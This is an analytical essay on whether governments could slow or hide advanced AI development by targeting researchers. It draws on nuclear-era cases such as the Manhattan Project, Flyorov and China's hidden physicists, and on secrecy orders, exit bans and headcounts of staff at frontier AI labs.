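# Could states hide or hold back advanced AI by targeting researchers?

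## What it means for a state to target researchers

Targeting is deliberate state action aimed at particular researchers because of what they know or are working on. It ranges from job offers and gag orders to detention and killing. Governments have used it since at least the Second World War, most notoriously against people who worked on nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence has again raised the question of whether a state could hold back a rival's research by targeting the people who do it, or hide its own research by taking its researchers out of public view. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, thought the danger real enough to propose government protection for American AI experts, loosely modelled on witness protection. The argument rests on a comparison with nuclear scientists, each part of which needs checking: AI experts too are few in number and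 of great military value, so losing a handful of them could stall a country's progress.

### What AI development takes

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust over billions or trillions of examples until the model's output is good. In 2020 the researcher Buchanan reduced the ingredients to a triad: computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) added energy as a fourth ingredient and, as a fifth, people and organisations, which they thought the triad had wrongly left out. Frazier uses nearly the same five and calls the people "talent".

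The mix of compute and labour changes from stage to stage. In pre-training, when a model picks up its general knowledge, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a leading training run costs about $500 million in compute alone. Post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular uses, takes less compute but a great deal of labour.

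How much researchers matter relative to chips is disputed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mostly to growth in training compute and only modestly to developers' proprietary techniques. If that is right, a state that wanted to slow a rival would do better to target its chips. But researchers and chips depend on each other. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some new algorithms take a lot of compute to develop, so a shortage of chips slows researchers too. A developer also needs people who can turn a hundred thousand chips into a working training run.

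### Why people are not like chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through hardware, compares the inputs to AI development on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect them, how easily an owner can keep others from using them, how easily they can be measured, and how few suppliers there are. It rates compute high on all four, and talent low on ease of measurement and medium on the other three.

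These are judgements rather than measurements, but there are good reasons for them. A data centre for large training runs can cover several football fields and draw dozens of megawatts. Only one user at a time can have a given share of a chip's capacity, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Nobody can cut others off from knowledge in this way. A researcher teaches colleagues, publishes and changes employers, so a state that removes her takes away only her future work and what she has not yet passed on. What she has not passed on includes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by working together and find hard to write down.

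Measuring what researchers contribute is the worse problem. Chips of a known type can be counted, but one exceptional researcher might contribute more than ten colleagues. The obvious measures are poor. Citation counts, for example, depend on the field and favour older scientists, according to the same study.

Unlike chips, researchers also have rights and can object to how their work is used. Google pulled out of Project Maven, a US military contract, after its employees protested. According to the study, civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what governments may do about talent, with some exceptions, such as visas, that are sometimes contentious. These limits constrain some states far more than others.

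### What a state might be after

Suppression means slowing or stopping research that a rival is doing, or that the state's own citizens are doing against their government's wishes. Concealment means that the state wants the research done but wants to keep outsiders from knowing that it exists, what it is for or how far along it is. Displacement means that research moves to another country, company or field because of pressure on researchers. A state may seek displacement, for instance by making life so unpleasant for a group of scientists that they leave, or cause it unintentionally while trying to suppress research.

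A single act can serve more than one of these aims. Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists at the end of the Second World War, both to deny Hitler a bomb and to use the captives' expertise in their own programmes. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark describe that race in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*.

Secret recruitment works the same way. It can give a state a foreign firm's expertise while hiding the project that uses it. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype of such a machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. One recruit received a large signing bonus and an identity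 card in a false name, and found old colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Nobody outside the compound was to know what they were building, or that they were there.

It is less clear how much the recruiting drained ASML. Some recruits had recently retired, so ASML had already lost their daily work and stood to lose only its exclusive access to what they knew. But recruiters from the Chinese company Huawei had also approached current employees. If those employees left, ASML would lose both their work and its exclusive access to their knowledge.

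### Covert, clandestine and open

Intelligence services distinguish between "covert" and "clandestine", which people often use as synonyms. A covert action hides its sponsor, though its effects may be visible, while a clandestine action, such as recruiting a foreign agent, is itself hidden. Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) gives the American legal definition of covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". This definition is too narrow here because it covers only conditions abroad and the statute excludes ordinary law enforcement, whereas governments often act against their own scientists. The distinction between hiding the sponsor and hiding the act still applies well enough.

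It helps to ask from whom the state is hiding. Nearly every instrument leaves at least one person who knows that something has happened.

| Instrument | Most hidden form available | Who knows anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Clandestine | The recruit |
| Secrecy order | Clandestine in the single case | The inventor |
| Visa refusal | Open; only the reason can stay hidden | The applicant |
| Exit controls | Open; the public may not hear of a single case | The traveller |
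| Prosecution | Open; the charge may be a pretext | The accused, the court and usually the public |
| Threats | Clandestine, if the recipient keeps quiet | The recipient |
| Abduction | Covert; clandestine only if others take the absence for something ordinary | Family and colleagues, who know that someone is missing |
| Killing | Covert; clandestine only if others take the death for natural or accidental | Everyone who learns of the death, though perhaps not its cause |

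American secrecy orders are the best documented of the quiet methods. Under a 1951 law, the government can block a patent and forbid disclosure of the invention if it judges that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", according to *invention secrecy 2018* (2018) from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An order lasts a year and can be renewed (Federal Register, 2025). Patent office figures in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government issued 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020.

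The total number of secrecy orders is public, but hardly anyone can find out what they cover, because the government has not released its current criteria. FAS's *invention secrecy 2013* (2013) reports that 21 of that year's 139 new orders fell on private inventors. It is not possible to tell from the counts how many orders, if any, concern AI. But the counts are evidence that a democracy can keep thousands of inventions secret at once without much public notice, so long as it admits to the practice in general. The inventors can go on working while their inventions are kept secret.

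A state can threaten one researcher in secret, but to frighten a whole field it needs other researchers to hear about the threat. In 1980 Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, allegedly bombed the home and the firm of an Italian engineer as a warning to Europeans involved in Iraq's nuclear project. Such an attack can be covert, with the state's role hidden, but if it were clandestine, with the attack itself hidden, the warning wouldn't reach the others.

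States can even kill researchers openly. Jordan and Whitlark observe that states historically targeted individual scientists covertly, but in June 2025 Israel immediately claimed responsibility for killing Iranian nuclear scientists. A state that wants to hide its role can't count on doing so for long. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, believed planners should assume that the American role in a covert action would eventually become public.

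Jordan and Whitlark use a much narrower definition of targeting. They count only scientists whom states captured, threatened, injured or killed to keep adversaries from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and they find nearly 100 instances from 1944 to 2025. This definition excludes hiring, secrecy orders and visa refusals. It also excludes what a government does to its own people for other reasons, such as the Soviet seizure of the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940. The definition is sensible for counting cases, since violence leaves records and job offers mostly don't. But it leaves out the methods that are easiest to use and hide, and we may learn nothing about recruitment from a finding about assassinations.

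### Some hard cases

The wider definition has trouble at its edges, which a few invented cases bring out.

Suppose a government offers an AI researcher three times her current salary. If any qualified applicant could have the job on those terms, the state is competing for staff like any other employer. If officials chose her from a list of a rival laboratory's staff, they are targeting her, even if the offer benefits her. One test of whether the state aims to suppress research is whether it would still pay her to do no work. Most states would presumably want both her work and the rival's loss, and the offer would look the same whatever the aim.

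A travel ban on a whole profession counts as targeting, even though the rule itself singles nobody out. A border guard can't recognise an AI engineer by sight, so somebody has to keep a list, and the ban then applies to the particular people on it. A ban triggered by a person's conduct is different. China appears to have both kinds. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) mentions reports that the authorities had already kept senior AI engineers from travelling. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026) reported that the formal rules of September 2026 provide for exit bans on people who break technology-trade regulations.

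Suppose a researcher resigns a week after someone warns him about his work. Whether a state targeted him depends on who gave the warning and why. If a foreign intelligence officer warned him to make him stop, that was a threat, and it would meet even Jordan and Whitlark's definition if he had been working on a nuclear weapon. If his own government was telling him about a danger, it was trying to protect him, though the effect on the research may be the same. Outsiders see only the resignation. Since people often resign for ordinary reasons, it is sensible to assume he did too unless there is evidence that a state was involved, although that assumption will sometimes be wrong.

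In the last case, a company tells certain employees to stop discussing a project because a government has asked it to. The state has acted through a proxy, and this is targeting if the request was aimed at those employees. It is also covert action in the everyday sense, because the employees know about the restriction but not who wanted it. The restriction wouldn't look strange, either. ASML binds all its employees to confidentiality for commercial reasons, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have plenty of trade secrets of their own. The government's aim is concealment if it wants the project to continue and suppression if it wants to keep other researchers from building on the results, though one order could easily serve both aims.

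### What decides the matter

Classifying an act doesn't settle whether it would work. For that, four questions matter.

1. Can a state identify the people whose loss would hurt? Frazier takes for granted that governments have lists. A list of famous names is easy to draw up, but the famous people may not be the ones a project depends on.
2. Does removing them slow the work? It might not, if colleagues know most of what they know, or if chips are the real constraint.
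3. Does the work go elsewhere? A project that shuts in one country and reopens in another has moved, possibly to somewhere the state likes even less.
4. Would anyone notice? Covert suppression can survive some suspicion, provided nobody can prove who was behind it. Concealment is more fragile, because a rival that merely suspects a hidden project may start one of its own.

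## How few the leading researchers are, and how visible

Frazier calls AI experts "few in number", which is enough to argue for protecting them. But a state could slow a rival by targeting researchers only if the rival's project depended on a small number of people and the state could identify those people and track their movements. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others.

### Bostrom's personal computer

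In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far outthink people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies were not yet looking very hard for promising AI projects. He thought they would probably start to monitor groups and individuals once prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be close. The academic Carrigan reproduces the passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*.

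Bostrom thought the difficulty of monitoring AI research would depend on what the agencies wanted. To track the leading project, they might only need to watch the several best-funded ones. To prevent all unauthorised work, they would have to watch far more widely, since many small projects and individuals could make at least some progress. AI research would be hard to monitor because it "requires only a personal computer", and some of the theory takes only pen and paper. Even so, he thought it wouldn't be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

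The remark about the personal computer no longer holds, at least for work at the frontier. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) made the point that fame is no substitute for this kind of money, writing about well-known researchers who had left to start their own companies.

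The leading projects are easier to find than Bostrom expected, because few organisations can pay for them and a data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to miss. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025. Someone with a pen and paper can still have an important idea unobserved, but turning it into a frontier model now requires a data centre.

Leading researchers may have become harder to identify. In 2014, a long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence was unusual enough to make someone stand out. The field now employs thousands of people, some of whom came for other reasons. A source told Axios in 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive had worried about recruits joining for the money rather than the mission.

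Carrigan criticizes Bostrom as politically naive for writing as if technology firms weren't already closely tied to the national security state. If Carrigan is right, a government may not need to monitor its own country's researchers from outside, because it can ask their employer.

### How many there are

Nobody outside the companies has a good count of their leading researchers. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic 300. OpenAI has since grown to roughly 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Even these totals are uncertain, because staff figures come out irregularly and Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming that recent growth has continued.

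Many of these employees are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs that the companies were advertising in March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. If OpenAI's staff had the same mix as its openings, about 300 of its 4,500 employees would be researchers. The true figure is probably higher. Openings show where a company wants to grow rather than who works there now, and many of the people who make a training run succeed are engineers who may not be counted as researchers.

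Author lists give another rough count. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, which describes the model's abilities and risks, has 265 authors. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which startled the industry in January 2025 with a capable and apparently cheap model called R1, credited between 39 and about 200 people on each of its first five papers. These figures come from a study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers, which brought the total to 356 authors.

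A long author list can include people who did no research. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 whose job was data annotation (labelling examples for the model to learn from) and 17 from business and compliance. The number of people who "matter" therefore depends heavily on the criteria used to count them.

| Group | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole staff, before its 2026 expansion | about 4,500 | Business Chief |
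| Authors of at least one of DeepSeek's seven main papers | 356 | Hoover Institution |
| Authors of OpenAI's o1 system card | 265 | Zegart and Johnston |
| Research and engineering staff on DeepSeek's V3 report | 148 | Zegart and Johnston |
| Authors of all seven DeepSeek papers | 31 | Hoover Institution |
| "Core contributors" to DeepSeek's R1 | 18 | Zegart and Johnston |

The bottom rows make targeting look feasible, but they are the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek decided whom to call a core contributor and did not use the label on every paper. Appearing on all seven papers shows that someone stayed around, which is some evidence of importance but not much. (One of the 31 was partly a data annotator.)

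If each of the five developers at the frontier of compute had a core the size of DeepSeek's, that would make very roughly 150 people in the world. If the 148 researchers and engineers on the V3 report are a better guide to who is needed, the total is closer to 750. Both figures are probably low, since the American companies are much bigger than DeepSeek, but "few in number" still describes the whole group. Whether losing five or ten of them would stop anything depends on how easily the others could take over their work.

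### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Outsiders have studied DeepSeek's staff in more detail than those of any other frontier project, and commentators have drawn strong conclusions from the results. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications. They found records for 211 people and affiliations for 201, and used the institutions listed on each person's publications to reconstruct their career history.

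Of the 201 people, 111, more than half, had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine (about 24%) had ever had an academic or professional tie to an American institution, and for 31 of them it lasted just one year. The 2026 update found a similar pattern in a larger group. Of 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions and 80 (about 30%) had some American tie. Seven in ten of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

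Drawing on the first study, Frazier thinks it "stands to reason" that, since only 200 or so researchers produced DeepSeek's breakthrough, the United States could have delayed it by monitoring the 50 with American experience and impeding their return to China. He adds that he isn't endorsing the tactic.

The inference looks much weaker once we consider how Zegart and Johnston identified these people, which was from names DeepSeek had already published. Before that, the researchers were scattered across 65 institutions in 26 states, with no more than three at any one institution, among a great many other foreign students and visitors. An official would have had to guess which of these students and visitors would later join a company that did not exist until 2023. Most of DeepSeek's core group were also never within reach. Of the 28 members whose affiliations are known, only eight had a tie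 to the United States.

The figures themselves may also be unreliable. The American institutions in the study's list include Pfizer, a children's hospital and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers so that databases don't confuse them. OpenAlex probably merged the records of different people with the same name, although a DeepSeek engineer may once have worked at a children's hospital. Such errors happen easily with Chinese names because many that are written with different Chinese characters are spelled the same in Latin letters. In *Significant errors in author information*, an online discussion among OpenAlex users, one user reported finding several mixed-up records after very little searching. The reply was that anyone who mainly needed author records was right not to trust them.

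Mixed-up records might also have made the team look more experienced than it was. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* described the team as current students and recent graduates. Zegart and Johnston found that the average author had 61 publications and the median author 24, and concluded that the team was more experienced than the press had thought. They may be right, but a database that credits a graduate student with a namesake's papers would give the same result. The two Hoover publications also differ on the core group's original median citation count, which is 501 in the first publication but given as roughly 700 in the update.

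Merged records add American ties that never existed, and missing records leave out real ones, so it is hard to tell whether "about a quarter" is too high or too low. The finding that more than half never left China is uncertain for the same reasons, but if anything it may be an underestimate, because false matches would tend to add foreign affiliations rather than remove them.

A growing fraction of the people behind a famous series of models seem to have left little trace in the academic record. In the first study, 22 of 223 authors, about 10%, had no known affiliation. In the update, it was 85 of 356, or 24%, though the two shares aren't strictly comparable because the update used a stricter rule for whom to include. Zegart and Johnston treated the people without affiliations in their first study as probably junior, since those with any publications had very few, and thought that leaving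 them out made little difference. That assumption is reasonable for a study of where people trained, but less so for working out whom a project needs, since three of the 31 people in the core group had no affiliation data either.

### What the pay shows

People who think a handful of researchers are irreplaceable usually point to what companies pay them. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive claimed that Meta had offered many of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, a figure Frazier himself calls somewhat unbelievable. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff costs exceeded $100,000 per person per month.

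Companies also act as if losing researchers harms them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes rivals that hire from the same small pool and repeatedly pay to recruit or keep the same people. Frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle remaining colleagues. One well-funded start-up had lost four of its founders within a year.

Meta's reported offers of $100 million each to many people at one rival are good evidence that skilled AI researchers are scarce relative to the money available to hire them. They give little reason to think that any one researcher is irreplaceable, because if Meta did make these offers, it thought many people were worth hiring at that price.

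Much of leading researchers' pay reflects how much money their companies spend and earn, so it is a poor guide to how hard they are to replace. Anthropic's compute bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter, so a researcher who makes that compute 1% more efficient saves the company about $100 million a quarter. It could be worth paying that researcher a fortune even if a dozen others could have found the same improvement, as long as rivals were bidding for all of them. Average pay is a poor guide too. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, put Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million a year. At that level the company can afford average staff costs of $1.2 million a year, and that average includes salespeople, who are not considered irreplaceable.

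Job offers also reflect things that have little to do with how much a project would suffer without the researcher. A company that hires a rival's researcher may be paying both to gain her work and to deprive the rival of it. Researchers also have reason to hold out for high pay now, since some expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, according to Axios.

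Pay can also understate how hard a researcher is to replace, as well as overstate it. An engineer who has spent five years learning the quirks of one company's training system may be very hard for that company to replace. But much of what she knows is useless elsewhere, so no rival will offer her $100 million and her employer doesn't have to match such an offer. A ranking of researchers by pay would put her near the bottom.

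### What outsiders can see

Ten years ago it was fairly easy to find out who was doing what in AI. Bostrom observed in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. He explained that companies allowed this because publishing lets researchers show their skill to peers and future employers. The most talented young people have the most to gain from it, so a company that wanted to hire them had to let them publish.

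The leading companies have since become much more guarded. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method. Bostrom's argument about hiring seems sound, but the companies became more guarded anyway, presumably because very high pay makes up for a lot of missing publications and, in a small industry, the likely employers already know who is good.

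When companies do publish, the long author lists name people but show little about who did what. DeepSeek's five papers used three different schemes for describing its contributors. A report credited only to the company reveals even less. At a large company like Google, most staff work on things other than AI, so an outsider also has to guess who is part of the AI effort.

Other sources of information have grown. Many researchers keep public professional profiles, and Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings every day. Denain and Hutcheson inferred from OpenAI's postings that the company was probably developing a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Outsiders may therefore learn about a project before they can identify anyone working on it.

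The press now reports researchers' job changes much as it reports footballers' transfers. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025*, a tally compiled from public reports, found 33 direct moves between five developers from January 2025 to late August 2026. A second tally on the same site, *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves*, found 38 over nearly the same period. Both counts are rough, and the first carries a caveat that it can't capture undisclosed moves.

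The press reported about two moves a month, while OpenAI's expansion plan called for about 12 new employees a day. The gap is enormous, although the two rates measure different things, since most of those hires would not be researchers and few would come straight from a rival. Journalists cover nearly every move by a few dozen famous people and hardly any by the thousands of others. They also report only who works for whom, not where each person is.

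Governments may know more than journalists, though the public evidence is thin. Frazier infers from past attacks on nuclear scientists that governments keep lists of AI experts. The reported Chinese travel bans on senior AI engineers are better evidence, but only of what a government knows about its own citizens. A state has tax and border records for the people who live in it and can question their employers, so it may be able to identify engineers who are unknown to the public. A foreign state starts with much less information, so the premise that researchers are easy to identify holds better for a government that wants to control or conceal its own research than for one that wants to suppress a rival's.

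### Famous people and useful people

Zegart and Johnston's citation figures give some idea of how fame is spread within a project. OpenAI's o1 system card lists authors with an average of 4,403 citations but a median of 338. A few very widely cited people pulled up the average, and most of their colleagues were little known outside the company. DeepSeek's authors had a lower average, 1,059, and a median of 249. Zegart and Johnston read the smaller gap as a sign that DeepSeek relied less on a handful of stars. The figures don't establish this, because citations measure how much other academics have used someone's published work, and much of the work behind a frontier model is never published.

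Some of that work is not recognisably AI research. The jobs that Denain and Hutcheson found include an engineer to direct the design of cooling systems for Anthropic's data centres and 21 roles connected with OpenAI's own chips. Other skills come only from experience, such as knowing why a training run across tens of thousands of chips keeps failing at the same point. The best person in the company at this may have no publications, no press coverage and an unremarkable job title.

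Famous researchers can be valuable too. They attract money and recruits, and some still have the best ideas. But many founders and chief scientists spend their time managing, and their best-known contributions are often in papers that everyone in the field has read. A foreign government that worked from the public record would end up with a list of famous researchers and little idea whether it included the people whose absence would slow the next model.

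## Whether a state could hide a project by taking researchers into it

If leading researchers are few and well known, a government that gathered them into a secret AI project ought to leave a conspicuous gap. People who discuss AI online often take comfort from this. They reason that the best-known researchers are still at their companies, so no government can have started an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The argument goes like this:

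1. A secret project to build advanced AI would need top researchers.
2. To join it, they would have to leave their jobs and drop out of public life.
3. The world would notice their absence and work out the reason.
4. So as long as no top researchers are missing, no such project exists, and none could stay hidden for long.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, should be only about 51% confident that missing researchers would give a project away. The Manhattan Project also counts against the conclusion, because it took in many of the world's best physicists and still surprised almost everyone.

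### What the Manhattan Project hid

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Physicists designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State made the uranium and plutonium.

The Manhattan Project was large, and it leaked often. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) notes that the project's declassified official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked roughly 13,000 newspapers and every radio station in the country to avoid mentioning atomic energy. *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) reports that the project's staff had counted 77 violations by September 1944. Compliance was voluntary, and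 the censors usually heard of a slip only after publication. Thousands of editors also learned from the request that the government cared about the subject.

The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks a newspaper column from March 1944 first. After a holiday in New Mexico, John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* wrote about a guarded city of five or six thousand people. He identified it as Los Alamos and named its chief as J. Robert Oppenheimer, "the Second Einstein". He also repeated local theories about its work, which included chemical weapons, explosives and a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, blocked a follow-up in *Time*. He considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

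So readers of a Cleveland newspaper could have learned of the site and its scientific director 17 months before Hiroshima. If the Axis powers noticed, they don't seem to have done much about it. Wellerstein attributes much of the project's secrecy to luck.

Groves did much better at hiding the project's purpose and scale. Most of the workers did not know what they were helping to make, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Very few people at Oak Ridge or Hanford knew that there were other sites. Wellerstein considers this perhaps the greatest success of the policy of dividing up information, because it kept people who had found one piece from seeing how big the whole project was. Quite a few outsiders guessed that someone was trying to build an atomic bomb, but they were less likely to guess that the United States had committed itself to having one by 1945 rather than, say, 1950.

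Nobody tried very hard to hide that physicists were doing war work. Almost everyone was expected to contribute to the war, and scientists had left their universities for radar, codebreaking and dozens of other secret projects. If a colleague stopped publishing and moved away without saying where, war work was an ordinary explanation, and a true though incomplete one.

In *The Last Secret*, a 1944 mystery novel by Albert Leffingwell, a physicist explains that sixteen or seventeen hundred of his colleagues are racing the Nazis to release the energy of the atom. The censors wrote to the publisher to complain. When a paperback edition came out anyway, the official in charge let it go on the grounds that the book was "a load of poppycock". Much of the book was nonsense, including the German death ray at the center of its plot. Readers had no way to tell that the part about the physicists was close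 to the truth, just as people in Santa Fe had no way to choose between explosives and the engine-stopping beam.

### Flyorov's inference and what the spies found

The best historical example of someone detecting a secret project by noticing what was missing comes from the Soviet Union. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. Scientific Russia's anniversary article about him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943.

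Flyorov noticed missing papers, but the same reasoning applies to missing people. A silence is stronger evidence of a secret project when it would have been unlikely without one. Suppose that government classification made a busy field ten times as likely to fall silent (the figure is invented). An observer who had thought the chances of a secret project were even should then put the odds at ten to one in favor. Flyorov was well placed to judge how unusual the silence was, because he had helped to discover spontaneous fission and knew how active the field had been. He could still have been wrong, since nuclear physicists might have stopped publishing because the war had moved them to radar work.

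Moscow knew of the Western work before his letter. Soviet intelligence had reported on British and American plans for a fission weapon shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. According to an archival note from the Wilson Center, intelligence reports and his own scientists prodded Stalin into starting a programme, but it was small and did not begin until late 1942 and early 1943. Its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, later had to plead for more support, citing the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad. A government can know about a rival's project for quite a while before it responds in earnest.

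Spies then supplied what nobody could have worked out from journals. They passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the episode might teach people who work on AI. Two spies separately gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured them that it was not American disinformation. The Soviets copied the design for their first test. The two most important sources were the physicists Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had fled Nazi Germany, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services.

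Both men were on the project because it needed good physicists too badly to be choosy. Taking researchers into a secret project hides their work from the public, but it also gives each of them valuable secrets that they could give away. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also blames the project's leaders, who cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. The spying probably saved the Soviets some time, though they could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

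### The editor and his subscribers

John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, a magazine many scientists read. According to a popular story, he noticed during the war that many subscribers were changing their addresses to Santa Fe or Los Alamos, and deduced that a secret technical project was under way there. If true, the story would be an excellent example to support the argument from missing researchers, because an editor in New York would have located the bomb project from his mailing list.

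The story probably isn't true. Contributors to an online discussion, *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, looked for a source and found none. The two main accounts of Campbell's wartime trouble with the authorities, both based on government files, don't mention the story. One contributor found an interview that Campbell gave to the *New Yorker* in August 1945, when he had every reason to boast, but found nothing useful in it. The same contributor consulted a biographer of Campbell, who had never found any evidence for the story either and thought it apocryphal.

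A forum thread is a weak source, and failing to find a document doesn't prove that nothing happened. But residents of Los Alamos got their mail through a box number in Santa Fe, so the versions of the story with Los Alamos addresses can't be right. The story also changes between tellings. Isaac Asimov told it in a 1974 lecture, and one contributor remembered his version as being about newsstand orders from Oak Ridge, not subscribers. A 1949 magazine article does mention unusually large newsstand sales at Oak Ridge, so Campbell may have learned after the war where his readers had been and then embellished the story.

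Campbell demonstrably worked out less than that. In July 1941 he published an article on atomic weapons that remarked on how quiet American scientists had become about fission. The article correctly named Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as two of the people trying to harness atomic energy. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, thinks this was just a good guess, since anyone who knew the field would have picked those two. Campbell also placed Niels Bohr, perhaps the most famous nuclear physicist alive, at Princeton, when Bohr was actually in occupied Denmark.

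Campbell later gave technical details to Cleve Cartmill, whose story "Deadline" described a uranium bomb in the March 1944 issue. A counter-intelligence officer visited Campbell's office that month, but the investigation found only publicly available information. In an August 1943 letter to Cartmill, Campbell had stated as fact that researchers already had uranium-235 in quantities "measured in pounds", although the separation plant at Oak Ridge had not yet started production. He correctly believed that people were working on the bomb but overestimated their progress.

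### China's missing physicists

China hid its bomb scientists in peacetime, and for much longer than the United States did. Wang Ganchang, an internationally known physicist, joined the weapons programme in 1961 and worked under another name for 17 years. Deng Jiaxian, who led much of the theoretical design, disappeared from public view in 1958, and his work became public only in 1986, shortly before he died.

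These absences were long, and physicists abroad who had known Wang could in principle have noticed his. But the Chinese state controlled the newspapers, the universities and the right to travel, so nobody there could safely ask in public about a scientist who had vanished. Chinese scientists also had little contact with Western ones, so one who went silent did not stand out.

Satellites revealed China's nuclear weapons programme instead. American analysts followed the construction of the test site at Lop Nur in photographs, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced in September 1964 that a test might be near. It came on October 16. The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb, but China exploded one made with uranium. Analysts could tell from the photographs that the project existed and roughly when a bomb would be ready, but not what was happening inside the buildings.

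The laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers worked under aliases suggests that China can still hide a project this way for a time. Reuters found out about the laboratory while the chipmaking machine they were building was still a prototype.

### Whether AI researchers would have to disappear

In 1942 American physicists worked mostly at universities, which lacked the plants that the bomb required, so the government had to build the plants and bring people to them. The leading AI researchers of 2026 already work for the companies that have the compute. A government that wanted secret work from them could arrange it with their employer, and they would keep working at the same office. An outsider who checked a list of top researchers every month would therefore find no one missing.

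Secret work inside technology companies has a poor record of staying secret, however. Google's part in Project Maven became public in 2018, as did Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine for China. Many employees opposed both projects, and a project that staff thought necessary for their country's safety might stay secret longer.

Missing papers would now be weak evidence of a secret government project. Frontier developers stopped publishing their most important methods for commercial reasons, so their silence is about as likely without such a project as with one. The ratio, which was ten in the earlier example, is now close to one. Someone who looked for missing papers today, as Flyorov did, would find many gaps in the conference proceedings and could not tell which ones mattered.

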